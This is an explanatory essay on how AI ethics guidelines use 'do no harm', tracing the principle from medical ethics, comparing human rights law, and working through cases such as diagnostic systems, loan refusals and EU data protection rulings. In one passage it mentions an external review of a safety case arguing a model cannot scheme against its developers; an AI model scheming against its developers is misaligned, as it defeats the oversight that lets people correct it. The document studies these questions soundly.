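# Defining harm for AI: what ethics guidelines leave open and what human rights can supply

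## Where "do no harm" comes from and what human rights are

Non-maleficence, the principle that one should not cause harm, comes from medical ethics. Since about 2016 it has become a standard item in AI guidelines, the non-binding documents in which companies, governments and professional bodies state principles for making or using artificial intelligence. Human rights are the rights that international instruments such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights attribute to every person. They come from law and diplomacy, and the corresponding duties fall mainly on states.

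Writers on AI ethics tend to draw on both traditions. *AI Harms*, teaching material from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, pairs them because each began as a response to violence against people with little power. Human rights followed the genocides of the mid-twentieth century, and modern bioethics followed the exposure, in the 1960s and 1970s, of experiments on people who had not consented. In one of these, the Tuskegee study, US government researchers observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them.

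### The principle in medicine

Doctors often quote the principle in Latin, *primum non nocere* ("first, do no harm"), and credit it to Hippocrates. The closest instruction in the Hippocratic writings is to do good or to do no harm, and historians have traced the Latin phrase back only to a book from 1860. Thomas Percival, the British physician who wrote the first developed modern account of health care ethics, thought the principle entitled a doctor to hide the truth from a patient if learning it might kill them. Few medical ethicists would now accept that so readily, because the patient's claim to know and decide now carries weight of its own.

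It owes that standing in good part to a book. In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which put four principles side by side. As Beauchamp explains in *The 'Four Principles' Approach to Health Care Ethics*, they require the following:

- respect for autonomy: respect the decision-making capacities of people who can decide for themselves;
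- non-maleficence: do not cause harm to others;
- beneficence: prevent harm, provide benefits, and balance benefits against risks and costs;
- justice: distribute benefits, risks and costs fairly.

Beauchamp recalls that principles suited the young field of bioethics because people from quite different professions could understand them fairly easily. This also made the principles easy to apply outside medicine later.

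The Belmont Report, a US commission's statement of ethics for research on human subjects, treated non-maleficence as part of beneficence. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts Beauchamp and Childress's two reasons for separating them. People ordinarily distinguish between not injuring others and helping them, and they consider the duty not to injure stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* adds a practical difference. Everyone must observe the prohibitions of non-maleficence towards everyone else, and lawmakers have a reason to punish people who break them, whereas the demands of beneficence need not extend to everyone and the law seldom enforces them. On this division, stopping a harm that a disease or another person would cause is a matter of beneficence, while non-maleficence concerns the harm one causes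 and the risks one imposes oneself. Beauchamp and Childress refuse to rank either duty above the other in every case because a small harm can bring a large benefit, as when a needle slightly harms a blood donor and the transfusion may save a life.

Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, they define harm in its basic sense as a setback to a person's interests, the things in which that person has a stake. As Della Croce (2023) explains in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence*, they distinguish this from a stronger sense in which harm is also wrongful, because it violates someone's rights without justification or excuse. A surgeon who amputates a leg for good reason and with consent harms the patient in the basic sense but does not wrong them. Rights therefore already had a place in the medical account, though these are moral rights in general, not the specific rights listed in a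 treaty. Harm need not be physical or intended. The standard for doctors is due care, which they fail to meet when they impose an unreasonable risk, whether knowingly or through carelessness.

Taken literally, "do no harm" would rule out most treatment. Surgeons cut tissue, chemotherapy damages healthy cells along with the tumour, and thermal ablation works by destroying tissue. Nikolic (2026), in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, argues that doctors choose among harms, and that they compare a treatment with the likely course of the untreated disease, rarely with perfect health. He concludes that non-maleficence no longer describes how medicine operates. That seems too strong, since he acknowledges that the principle's leading exponents never took it literally. But his point about comparison matters, because calling a treatment harmful requires a baseline, a situation to compare with the patient's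 actual one. In medicine, that baseline is usually the expected course of the illness without treatment.

### How the four principles reached AI

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Of these, 88% were released after 2016, and 60 included non-maleficence in some form.

The best-known link to medicine came from a group that wanted to bring order to this output, the European initiative AI4People, launched in February 2018. Its scientific committee, twelve experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, took 47 principles from six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI and a report by a House of Lords committee. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared these with the four principles of bioethics and found that the four fitted surprisingly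 well. To cover what the four left out, they added a fifth principle, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and find out who is responsible for it.

In this exercise, non-maleficence was a heading for quite different warnings. The most common was about privacy, which five of the six documents included as a principle. Others concerned an AI arms race, systems that improve themselves, and misuse in general. Floridi and colleagues note that the documents leave it unclear whether the people developing AI or the technology itself should do no harm. They answer that the aim is to prevent harm from either source, accidental or deliberate, but they do not say what makes something a harm. A year later, Floridi and Cowls (2019) restated the scheme in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* and warned that the meaning of each principle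 was contested and that similar terms often stood for different things.

The omission is easy to make because the principle hardly seems to need explaining. In *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) think it is more plausibly self-evident than any other general ethical principle. But they point out that accepting it does not settle what a harm is, when harming is permissible, or which beings the prohibition protects.

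It is harder to say how far AI4People shaped later guidelines. AI4People itself states that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted its framework in 2019. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists the expert group's principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. This list clearly resembles AI4People's, but it omits beneficence, and "prevention of harm", judging by its name, is something Beauchamp and Childress would have classed under beneficence.

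AI ethics still uses the medical model. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) gives engineers a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable. The template states non-maleficence as "do no unjustified harm". *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for AI systems that interact in humanlike ways, cites Beauchamp and Childress for a duty to refrain from foreseeable harm. Under this framework, what counts as harm depends on how a response affects a particular user in their situation.

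Doctors could work with some vagueness in "do no harm" because their profession supplied much of what the principle left out. In Mittelstadt's comparison of medicine and AI development, a doctor puts the patient's interests first and shares with other doctors the aim of promoting that patient's health. Professional codes and regulation turn this into a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient. A system's users, the people it makes decisions about and the company that pays for it may all want different things, and the company owes its fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Mittelstadt grants that hospitals also have budgets to meet, but argues that strict regulation keeps the patient's interests from getting lost. He wrote before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so some developers now have more legal duties than he describes, but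 those duties still do not require them to put users' interests first.

Medicine also had a body of practice. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has since expanded it into a highly detailed document. The crimes of Nazi doctors led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Ethics committees, licensing boards and decided cases turned general principles into rules for particular situations, so clinicians rarely reason from the principles themselves. A doctor without a definition of harm can therefore still find out what the profession regards as harming a patient. An AI developer has much less to consult and may never see how a design decision affects people.

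Researchers have not filled the gap by measurement either. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 791 measures for evaluating AI against ethical principles, found that about 90% of them fell under fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. The remaining tenth or so covered non-maleficence and six other principles. Unfair treatment and loss of privacy are also harms, so the figures suggest that people do measure harm, but mostly the kinds that already have their own names.

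### Human rights and who owes them

States have negotiated written lists of human rights, and the table gives the five instruments that matter most here, with one right from each.

| Instrument | Adopted | Whom it binds | Example of a right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 1948, United Nations | Nobody directly: it is a declaration | Life, liberty and security of person (Article 3) |
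| European Convention on Human Rights | 1950, Council of Europe | The Council's member states | Respect for private and family life (Article 8) |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 1966, United Nations | States that ratify it | Freedom from torture, and from medical experiments without consent (Article 7) |
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 1966, United Nations | States that ratify it | Education (Article 13) |
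| Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union | 2000, European Union | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Protection of personal data (Article 8) |

The two covenants of 1966 turned most of the Universal Declaration into treaty law, but only for the states that ratify them. The United States has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. In Europe, individuals can complain to a court in Strasbourg about violations of the Convention. EU law calls the rights in its Charter fundamental rights, and they include a separate right to data protection that the older lists do not have.

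Most of these rights allow exceptions. Lawyers call any act that limits what a right protects an "interference". They call it a "violation" only if it cannot be justified under the rules for that right, which commonly require the interference to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

A negative right is a right not to be interfered with, such as the right not to be tortured. A positive right is a right to be provided with something, such as education. A torturer breaches a negative right by acting, while a state that builds no schools breaches a positive right by failing to act. Non-maleficence and beneficence divide along much the same line, so "do no harm" fits negative rights more readily than positive ones. But the line is not sharp. The covenant on civil and political rights contains mostly negative rights, but it also entitles defendants who cannot pay for a lawyer to a free one where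 the interests of justice require it. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights contains mostly positive rights but also protects the freedom to form trade unions.

Human rights duties fall primarily on states. International lawyers divide them into duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. A state respects privacy when its own police do not monitor people without justification. It protects privacy when it stops others, including companies, from doing so. It fulfils a right by taking active steps towards it, such as paying for schools.

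Human rights treaties address states, but private companies develop most AI. The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* partly fill this gap. They apply to all companies, whatever their size or sector. Under them, a company should "avoid infringing on the human rights of others" and address the adverse impacts in which it is involved. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles on 16 June 2011, but they are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. The UN framework behind them combines companies' responsibility to respect human rights with the state's duty to protect those rights and access to remedies for victims.

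The UN text asks a company to avoid causing or contributing to adverse impacts through its own activities. It also asks the company to try to prevent or mitigate impacts directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even where it did not contribute to them. A firm that licenses face-recognition software to a security contractor would therefore have to consider how the contractor uses it. The UN prescribes due diligence, which means looking for such impacts in advance and dealing with them, the most severe first. This is close to a doctor's duty of due care, except that its reference point is a list of rights instead of a patient.

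Most AI guidelines forbid harm without defining it. Many of them point to human rights at the place where the definition would go.

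## What a definition of harm has to settle

The rule "AI must not cause harm" cannot be applied to a particular system until someone has settled five questions: who or what can suffer harm, in what respect, compared with which baseline, how much harm is enough to count, and when causing it is justified. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) note in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that stakeholders had told the Commission it needed to define the word. They add that automated systems lack the informal understanding of harm that human professionals bring to their work. This was truer in 2022 than it is now, because language models learn ordinary usage from their training text. But ordinary usage leaves all five questions open, and for each there is a simple AI case in which two reasonable answers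 lead to opposite verdicts.

### Who or what can suffer harm

Suppose a company cools a data centre with water from a remote marsh that nobody uses, and the marsh dries out. The company has caused harm if ecosystems can be harmed, but not if only people can. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), which sorts possible victims into classes from individuals to institutions and non-human life, links such disagreements to moral theory. In rights-based ethics, the question is whether someone has violated the rights of a being that has them. In environmental ethics, damage to a forest or an ocean is wrong even if it affects no human directly.

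Groups and whole societies are a more common source of dispute. A recommendation system may leave each user about as well off as before and still make a town's public debate worse. *A Feminist View of Medical AI Harm* (Baleshta, 2023) draws on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha to argue that legal risk assessments concentrate on individuals and overlook harms to society. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) lists both kinds of harm, with separate entries for the deterioration of a person's health and damage to public health. But its general definition covers damage to "third-parties", which, read literally, leaves out the person using the system, though this is very likely unintended.

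### In respect of what

A definition of harm has to settle whether distress counts. A user might ask a chatbot for an honest opinion of the manuscript of a novel, get an accurate but discouraging reply, and be miserable for a week. The chatbot has caused harm if distress counts, but not if harm is limited to damage to health, money or freedom. Both positions are reasonable. Porter and colleagues list anxiety among the harms that AI can cause, along with addiction and trauma. But a developer who treats every bad feeling as a harm has a reason to build a chatbot that flatters its users.

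EU data protection law lets people claim compensation for "non-material damage", so European courts have had to decide whether hurt feelings count. The legal news site JD Supra describes an Austrian who claimed €1,000 because he was offended and upset that the postal company had used his data to attribute a political affinity to him. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the law does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum degree of seriousness.

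In a later case, a bank had disclosed a job applicant's failed salary negotiations to an outsider. The Court of Justice had to decide whether everyday feelings such as anger and worry can count as damage on their own, according to the law firm Heuking's *Update Data Protection No. 181*. In September 2025 the court ruled that they can, heise online's *Job application data breach* reports. Reed Smith's *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages* notes that German law had traditionally been stricter, and that claimants must still prove both the feelings and their cause. Before the ruling, then, the same upset could count as damage in one court and not in another. The ruling covers breaches of data protection law, so the novelist could not rely on it.

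A definition of harm also goes wrong if it counts causes of harm as harms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) criticize a Microsoft taxonomy for classifying "inadequate fail-safes" as an AI harm. An inadequate fail-safe may lead to an injury, but nobody is worse off until it does.

### Compared with which baseline

Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans and recommends surgery. It is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Everyone agrees that a doctor would probably have caught it. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan, and concludes that the patient was harmed. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy available, that the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy, and that the patient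 was therefore not harmed.

Beckers and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it causes an outcome worse than a default, which may vary with the context. They regard disagreement about the default as a feature, since it shows what the family and the hospital are really arguing about. This helps in analysing a dispute, but somebody still has to state the default to resolve it.

Two definitions of harm can use the same comparator and still reach different verdicts. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) compares two formal definitions that both use the existing standard of care as the baseline. Let Y(new) and Y(old) be the outcomes the same patient would have under the new and old treatments, and let u be a score for how good an outcome is.

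- Counterfactual harm exists if the probability that Y(new) is worse than Y(old) is above zero. In other words, some patients do worse than they would have done.
- Interventionist harm exists if the average of u(Y(new)) is lower than the average of u(Y(old)). In other words, patients do worse on average.

Suppose doctors would find 900 of 1,000 operable tumours, and the system finds 950 but misses 30 that doctors would have found. The system causes counterfactual harm to those 30 patients, but no interventionist harm, because it finds 50 more tumours overall.

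The choice has practical consequences. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so a clinical trial can measure interventionist harm but can usually only put limits on how common counterfactual harm is. Counting the patients who do worse can also give circular results, as Sawant and Stensrud show with an invented example about latent tuberculosis. From worst to best, their outcomes are death, extensive drug resistance, multiple drug resistance, latent disease, cure with side effects and cure without side effects.

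| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent disease |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug resistance, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of the patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that compared each treatment only with the one before it would approve both changes and end up with something worse than it started with. A developer who compares each version of a model only with the previous one could make the same mistake.

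Sawant and Stensrud prefer average scores because averages cannot produce a circular ranking like this one. But averages let gains for some patients cancel out the deaths of others, which is what the family objects to.

### How much is enough

A definition of harm has to settle how serious damage must be to count. English personal injury law ignores negligible damage, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Sensitisation to allergy is physical injury* (2018) explains, whereas EU data protection law has no such minimum. A definition also has to settle when harm becomes severe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out how the company intends to prevent "severe harm" from highly capable AI but does not specify the threshold. It places human extinction clearly above the threshold and harms that happen regularly below it, and leaves everything in between for society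 to decide.

Outside reviewers later examined the company's safety case for a model, a structured argument that the model is safe because it cannot scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they received no definition of severe harm and had to write one before they could continue. After searching the literature, they settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or an economic impact of more than a billion. One text they consulted, New York's RAISE Act, defines harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or severely injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth over a billion dollars. If a faulty AI ambulance dispatch system caused 70 deaths in one night, the harm would be catastrophic under the Act but would not be severe under the reviewers' definition unless it also met one of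 their other two thresholds.

A threshold for harm must also specify whether it applies to each person or to society as a whole. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives the example of a vaccination programme in which a few people react badly. Working out the harm to each of them does not settle how to add it up for society. A billing error that takes two euros from each of a million customers is trivial for each of them but adds up to a large loss.

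### When causing harm is justified

A bank's model correctly predicts that a shopkeeper would default on a loan, so the bank refuses to lend and the shop closes. Jobin and colleagues found some guidelines under which AI should never cause foreseeable harm, and others under which some damage is unavoidable and developers should assess, reduce and mitigate the risk. The bank has breached a ban on all foreseeable harm, since it could foresee that the shop would close. If the principle forbids only unjustified harm, as in the template by Porter and colleagues, the bank can argue that it has no duty to lend money it will not get back.

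The definition then has to explain "unjustified", including whose benefit may outweigh whose loss and whether accuracy is a sufficient defence. The prediction might be accurate partly because banks have refused credit to that neighbourhood for decades. In that case, some people would think the current refusal much harder to justify.

### What an undefined principle costs

Two hospitals could sign the same promise to do no harm without noticing that they disagree about the baseline. One might take the family's view and reject the scan-reading system, while the other takes the view of the hospital in the dispute and buys it. Both would believe they had kept their promise.

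Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that this is normal in AI ethics. Shared principles cannot be expected to work as they do in medicine, he argues, because AI development lacks medicine's fiduciary duties, professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and ways of holding practitioners to account. People can sincerely and rationally hold conflicting views of what terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" mean, and the conflict appears only when someone applies the terms. The cases above suggest that harm belongs with these terms, though it is not one of his examples. *From What to How* (2019) similarly calls the consensus among AI guidelines fragile, because their wording differs slightly, so readers cannot be sure that the same meaning is intended.

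Mittelstadt's most useful point for anyone drafting a definition is that each choice made in turning a principle into a rule needs its own defence. Nobody can deduce a rule about brain scans from "do no harm". Widespread agreement on the principle does not extend to the rules people derive from it, so a company cannot justify its own threshold for harm by citing the worldwide consensus on non-maleficence.

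A vague principle is also very hard to break. Mittelstadt notes that a developer can sign up to one without giving anything up and improve its reputation at once. Signing up may also give policymakers a reason not to regulate. He cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis, which found that having a code makes no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforces it and builds it into its culture. An organisation can't enforce a code if nobody can tell what counts as a breach, and even a precise definition would probably achieve little without enforcement.

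In the meantime, whoever writes the risk assessment decides what counts as harm. Mittelstadt complains that developers are left to specify contested concepts "as they see fit". In the DeepMind review, the reviewers defined harm after the company declined to decide on society's behalf. Their threshold was sensible, but another team could have read the same literature and set it at 50 deaths. Chatham House, the British policy institute, considers non-maleficence too abstract to translate easily into governance, and quotes the human rights lawyer Philip Alston as saying that "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours".

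The definition can also affect who takes part in the discussion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, so that work on bias and privacy belongs to it as much as work on catastrophes. They point out that a field's boundaries influence its priorities and which experts are heard in politics. If they are right, a narrow definition of harm would exclude some of those experts.

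### The case for leaving harm undefined

Courts often manage without a definition. In 2018 Lady Black had to decide, in *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc*, whether factory workers had suffered a personal injury. Their employer had exposed them to platinum salts, which had sensitised them. They had no symptoms, but further exposure could set off an allergic reaction, so they could no longer work with platinum. The UK Supreme Court acknowledged in its press summary that no decided case defined the kind of personal injury for which people can sue. According to the barristers' chambers 12KBW, Lady Black worked instead from two earlier cases about lung damage, including one in which judges had refused compensation for symptomless scarring caused by asbestos. From such decisions she drew the idea of a physical change that makes someone "appreciably worse off" in health or capability. The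 workers met that test, and the court unanimously found in their favour.

This is a good argument against insisting on a definition in every setting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains why the method works. Judges look for patterns in past decisions, extend them to the new case and give reasons, which later judges must take into account. Medicine works in much the same way. But the Supreme Court's phrase already settles some of the questions a definition has to answer. "Health or capability" identifies what must be affected, and "appreciably" indicates how much. The courts arrived at the phrase through decades of disputes, and even then two lower courts had decided against the platinum workers. A guideline without a body to decide cases has no comparable way of becoming clearer.

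AI researchers have started to borrow the method. Caputo describes attempts to align models by giving them collections of cases to reason from. Public databases of AI incidents are one possible source of cases. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* treats a harm as actual when press articles and other public sources explicitly report that it occurred. A record made on that basis shows what people have called harm, but it doesn't include a ruling on whether they were right.

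Another worry is that a fixed definition will miss new harms. Pownall and Kanayama expect AI to keep producing them, and think this makes the risks harder to define. The worry is justified if the definition is a closed list, but a definition in terms of interests and setbacks does not need to name each harm in advance. It would cover voice-cloning fraud even if nobody had foreseen it, because the victims are worse off. Leaving the word undefined doesn't solve the problem either, because readers fall back on the harms they already have in mind. Baleshta blames the lack of an explicit concept of harm for gaps in existing approaches, including their neglect of harm to society. If a definition in a guideline does miss a harm, it is also easier to revise than one in a law.

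The most serious argument is that vague wording makes agreement possible. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls agreements "incompletely theorized" when people accept something without sharing a full account of why they accept it or what follows from it. He describes three forms:

- People agree on a general principle but not on its application. They all think murder is wrong and disagree about abortion.
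- People agree on a principle of middling generality, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, but disagree both about the theory behind it and about particular cases.
- People agree on the outcome of a case and on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory.

Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on outcomes, and most of his praise is for that. Such agreement lets people with different values live together, suits judges who have little time, and leaves room for moral views to change. The side that loses a decision can keep its convictions. He illustrates this with the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had passed. Sunstein admits that such agreements can be unjust, and that the commission may have adopted old prejudices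 by following past practice.

"AI must not cause harm" is an agreement on a general principle. Sunstein grants that such agreements have helped countries adopt constitutions and helped the US Congress create agencies with instructions to make regulation "feasible" or "reasonable". But people who were not party to the agreement then have to decide what the principle requires. In Sunstein's examples, these are officials and judges with the authority to do so, whereas under an AI guideline they are usually the developers it is meant to restrain.

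The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommends incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. It mentions the view that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rests on such an agreement. If so, the Declaration is a poor precedent for vagueness, because its supporters could disagree about why torture is wrong and still ban it in writing. People drafting a guideline could likewise agree on verdicts for particular cases before looking for wording that fits them. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes a similar practice among lawyers, who move to something more particular when they disagree about an abstraction.

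Guidelines can therefore justifiably leave a question open if they are backed by an institution that decides cases, publishes its reasons and follows its earlier decisions. They can then name that institution as the body that will answer it. Most AI guidelines have no such institution.

### The five questions as a checklist

A draft is ready when two people who apply it separately to the test cases reach the same verdicts.

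| Question | What the text has to state | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what can suffer harm? | Whether users, groups, society, animals and ecosystems count as well as other individuals | A data centre dries out a marsh that nobody uses |
| In respect of what? | Which interests count, and whether distress is enough by itself | A chatbot's honest answer makes a user miserable |
| Compared with which baseline? | What the alternative is, and whether to compare results for each person or on average | A diagnostic system beats doctors overall and misses a tumour that a doctor would have found |
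| How much is enough? | The minimum, any threshold for severe harm, and whether small losses to many people add up | A faulty dispatch system causes 70 deaths |
| When is causing harm justified? | Whose benefit may outweigh whose loss, and who decides | A bank correctly predicts a default and refuses the loan |

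## What guidelines and laws say harm is

Anyone who has to define harm can start from many existing texts. A survey by Jobin and colleagues found non-maleficence in 60 of 84 guidelines. This figure is accurate and is the usual evidence that the texts agree, but it measures something looser than agreement that AI must do no harm.

### What the surveys counted

Jobin and colleagues used keywords such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI" to find the documents, then classified their contents by hand. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in the documents, and two researchers then grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles. The group they named non-maleficence contains nine labels: non-maleficence, security, safety, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, and non-subversion. A company's promise to secure its servers against hackers therefore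 counts as non-maleficence, as does a promise never to injure anybody.

This kind of coding can show how common a concern is and which concerns tend to appear together, but not whether a guideline defines its terms or whether two guidelines with the same label would lead to the same verdict on a case. It also makes comparisons between principles risky. Jobin and colleagues point out that non-maleficence appears about 1.5 times as often as beneficence, and infer that the AI community puts preventing harm before doing good. But part of the difference probably comes from counting security and safety as non-maleficence, since people ask for both in almost any software.

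The harms that the surveyed guidelines mentioned were mainly discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily harm. A few guidelines mentioned psychological, emotional or economic harm, damage to infrastructure, or the loss of trust or skills. One mentioned that technology might outpace regulation, which is a possible cause of harm and not a harm. Jobin and colleagues cite 20 different documents for the three main kinds of harm, and the rarer kinds add only one more. If those citations are complete, about two thirds of the 60 guidelines did not specify the kind of harm. This is a rough estimate, because the citations may only be examples.

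The same survey also lists discrimination and privacy separately from harm. Justice and fairness, the group that includes non-discrimination, appears in 68 documents, and privacy in 47. If a guideline already forbids discrimination and intrusions on privacy, and uses "harm" mainly for these and bodily injury, then "do no harm" adds little more than a ban on injuring people. Explanations can even be circular across guidelines. Some explain harm as unfair treatment, while a New Zealand text quoted in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) explains fairness as AI systems not unjustly harming people.

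Corrêa and colleagues examined 200 documents from 37 countries and grouped their principles differently. They put beneficence and non-maleficence into a single category, which appears in 74% of the Asian documents and 34.4% of the American ones. They put safety and security into another category with reliability and trustworthiness, which appears in 78% of all the documents. These percentages cannot be compared with the 71% that Jobin and colleagues found for non-maleficence, because a guideline that mentions only security would count towards that 71% but not towards Corrêa and colleagues' category for beneficence and non-maleficence.

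Other reviews differ. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared about twenty prominent guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and justice appeared most often. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) brings together several such reviews, including one of 93 guidelines and studies that found 54 principles, eight of them widely shared. Non-maleficence is among the eight. It is clearly common, but how common depends a good deal on how each reviewer classifies the principles.

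These counts are now mostly of historical interest. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2019, and 129 of the 200 documents in the later survey date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots came into wide use. Only 111 of the 200 explain what they mean by AI, so harm is not the only central term that many leave undefined. Most research papers on algorithmic harm don't define harm either. Legislators and AI companies have since written texts that are much more specific about harm and are better models for drafters.

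### How to read a text for its meaning of harm

The sentence that creates the commitment, usually one with "shall", "must" or "will not", is a useful place to start. Mission statements and preambles often mention harm too, but they create no obligations that anyone could breach.

The texts attach different consequences to harm. In one, the company refuses a project; in another, the law bans a product; in a third, the developer has to publish a document. Many disagreements about whether a definition is too narrow are about what the definition is for, since a narrow definition may be a sensible trigger for an expensive duty but a poor account of what a company should avoid doing.

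A rule's scope often depends more on words such as "overall", "significant" and "catastrophic" than on the word "harm". It also depends on exclusions, which may be far from the rule they limit. In New York's law on advanced AI, the provision that disregards falls in share prices is in a separate section, several pages after the definition it qualifies. OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote, and the EU's AI Act leaves part of the meaning to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

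Finally, the reader can apply the text to the test cases for the five questions. Most texts use the word "harm" without defining it, list kinds of harm or set a numerical threshold. Many others refer to human rights. Developers' instructions to their own models are a separate type of document because a model has to apply them. The examples below include laws as well as guidelines because laws contain the most precise wording and people who write guidelines often borrow from them.

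### The word alone

In June 2018 Google published AI principles that included a list of applications it would not pursue. The list began with technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and it would add appropriate safety constraints. Other entries covered weapons, surveillance, and uses that violate international law and human rights.

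Google did not define harm, but the word "overall" suggests adding up a technology's good and bad effects and judging the total. On that reading, the scan-reading system that finds more tumours than doctors but misses one patient's would pass easily, and the family's complaint would carry little weight. Google also does the weighing, since the test is what it believes. The wording leaves open whose benefits count. The bank's savings might outweigh the shopkeeper's loss, or they might be irrelevant because the bank is Google's customer and the shopkeeper is not.

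Google's principles also show what a survey can leave out. Jobin and colleagues cite them, along with five other documents, for the view that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. They probably had in mind a passage elsewhere in the principles, where Google promised to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm. But someone who read only the survey would not learn that Google accepted material risks of harm if the benefits were large enough.

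On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Google still weighs benefits against risks, and now undertakes to develop and deploy AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It also undertakes to use testing, monitoring and safeguards to mitigate harmful outcomes. But it no longer has a category of "overall harm" that it rules out in advance, which matters more for a definition of harm than the dropped promise about weapons that news coverage focused on. The practical difference may be small, because the old category already depended on Google's own judgement.

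When someone has to apply an undefined principle, they usually import a definition from elsewhere. Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, propose automatic tests of whether generative AI systems break ethical principles. They take their principles from the list by Corrêa and colleagues, and one of these is "do no harm". A program can't test for that directly, so they adopt the categories of an existing taxonomy of harmful online content:

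- hate and harassment, such as threats and the publication of someone's private details;
- self-inflicted harm, such as the promotion of eating disorders;
- ideological harm, such as extremism and misinformation;
- exploitation, such as scams and child sexual abuse material.

This is a reasonable list for moderating a website, but as a reading of "do no harm" it leaves out a wrong diagnosis, a refused loan and a crashed car. It can also count harmless output as harm. In one type of test, Tan and colleagues insert an offensive keyword into an ordinary programming task, for example by renaming part of a program "genocide". The model fails if it produces the code anyway, although it's hard to see who would be worse off. They had to choose some list, but the one they chose tests a model's content, while the principle is about harm to people.

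### Lists of kinds of harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Two of the bans apply only if the system causes "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to cause it. One covers systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Act's definitions do not include "significant harm", but a recital mentions "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests.

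The European Commission published guidelines on these bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are the fullest official explanation of the phrase. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It sets no numerical threshold for when a harm is significant, which depends on the circumstances of the case, including how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

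This settles much more than Google's wording did. The victim can be the user, another person or a group. Psychological harm counts, so the novelist whose manuscript the chatbot criticized could claim harm. The claim would still fail, because a miserable week is hardly significant harm and an honest opinion is not manipulation. The dried-out marsh doesn't count unless people suffer from its loss.

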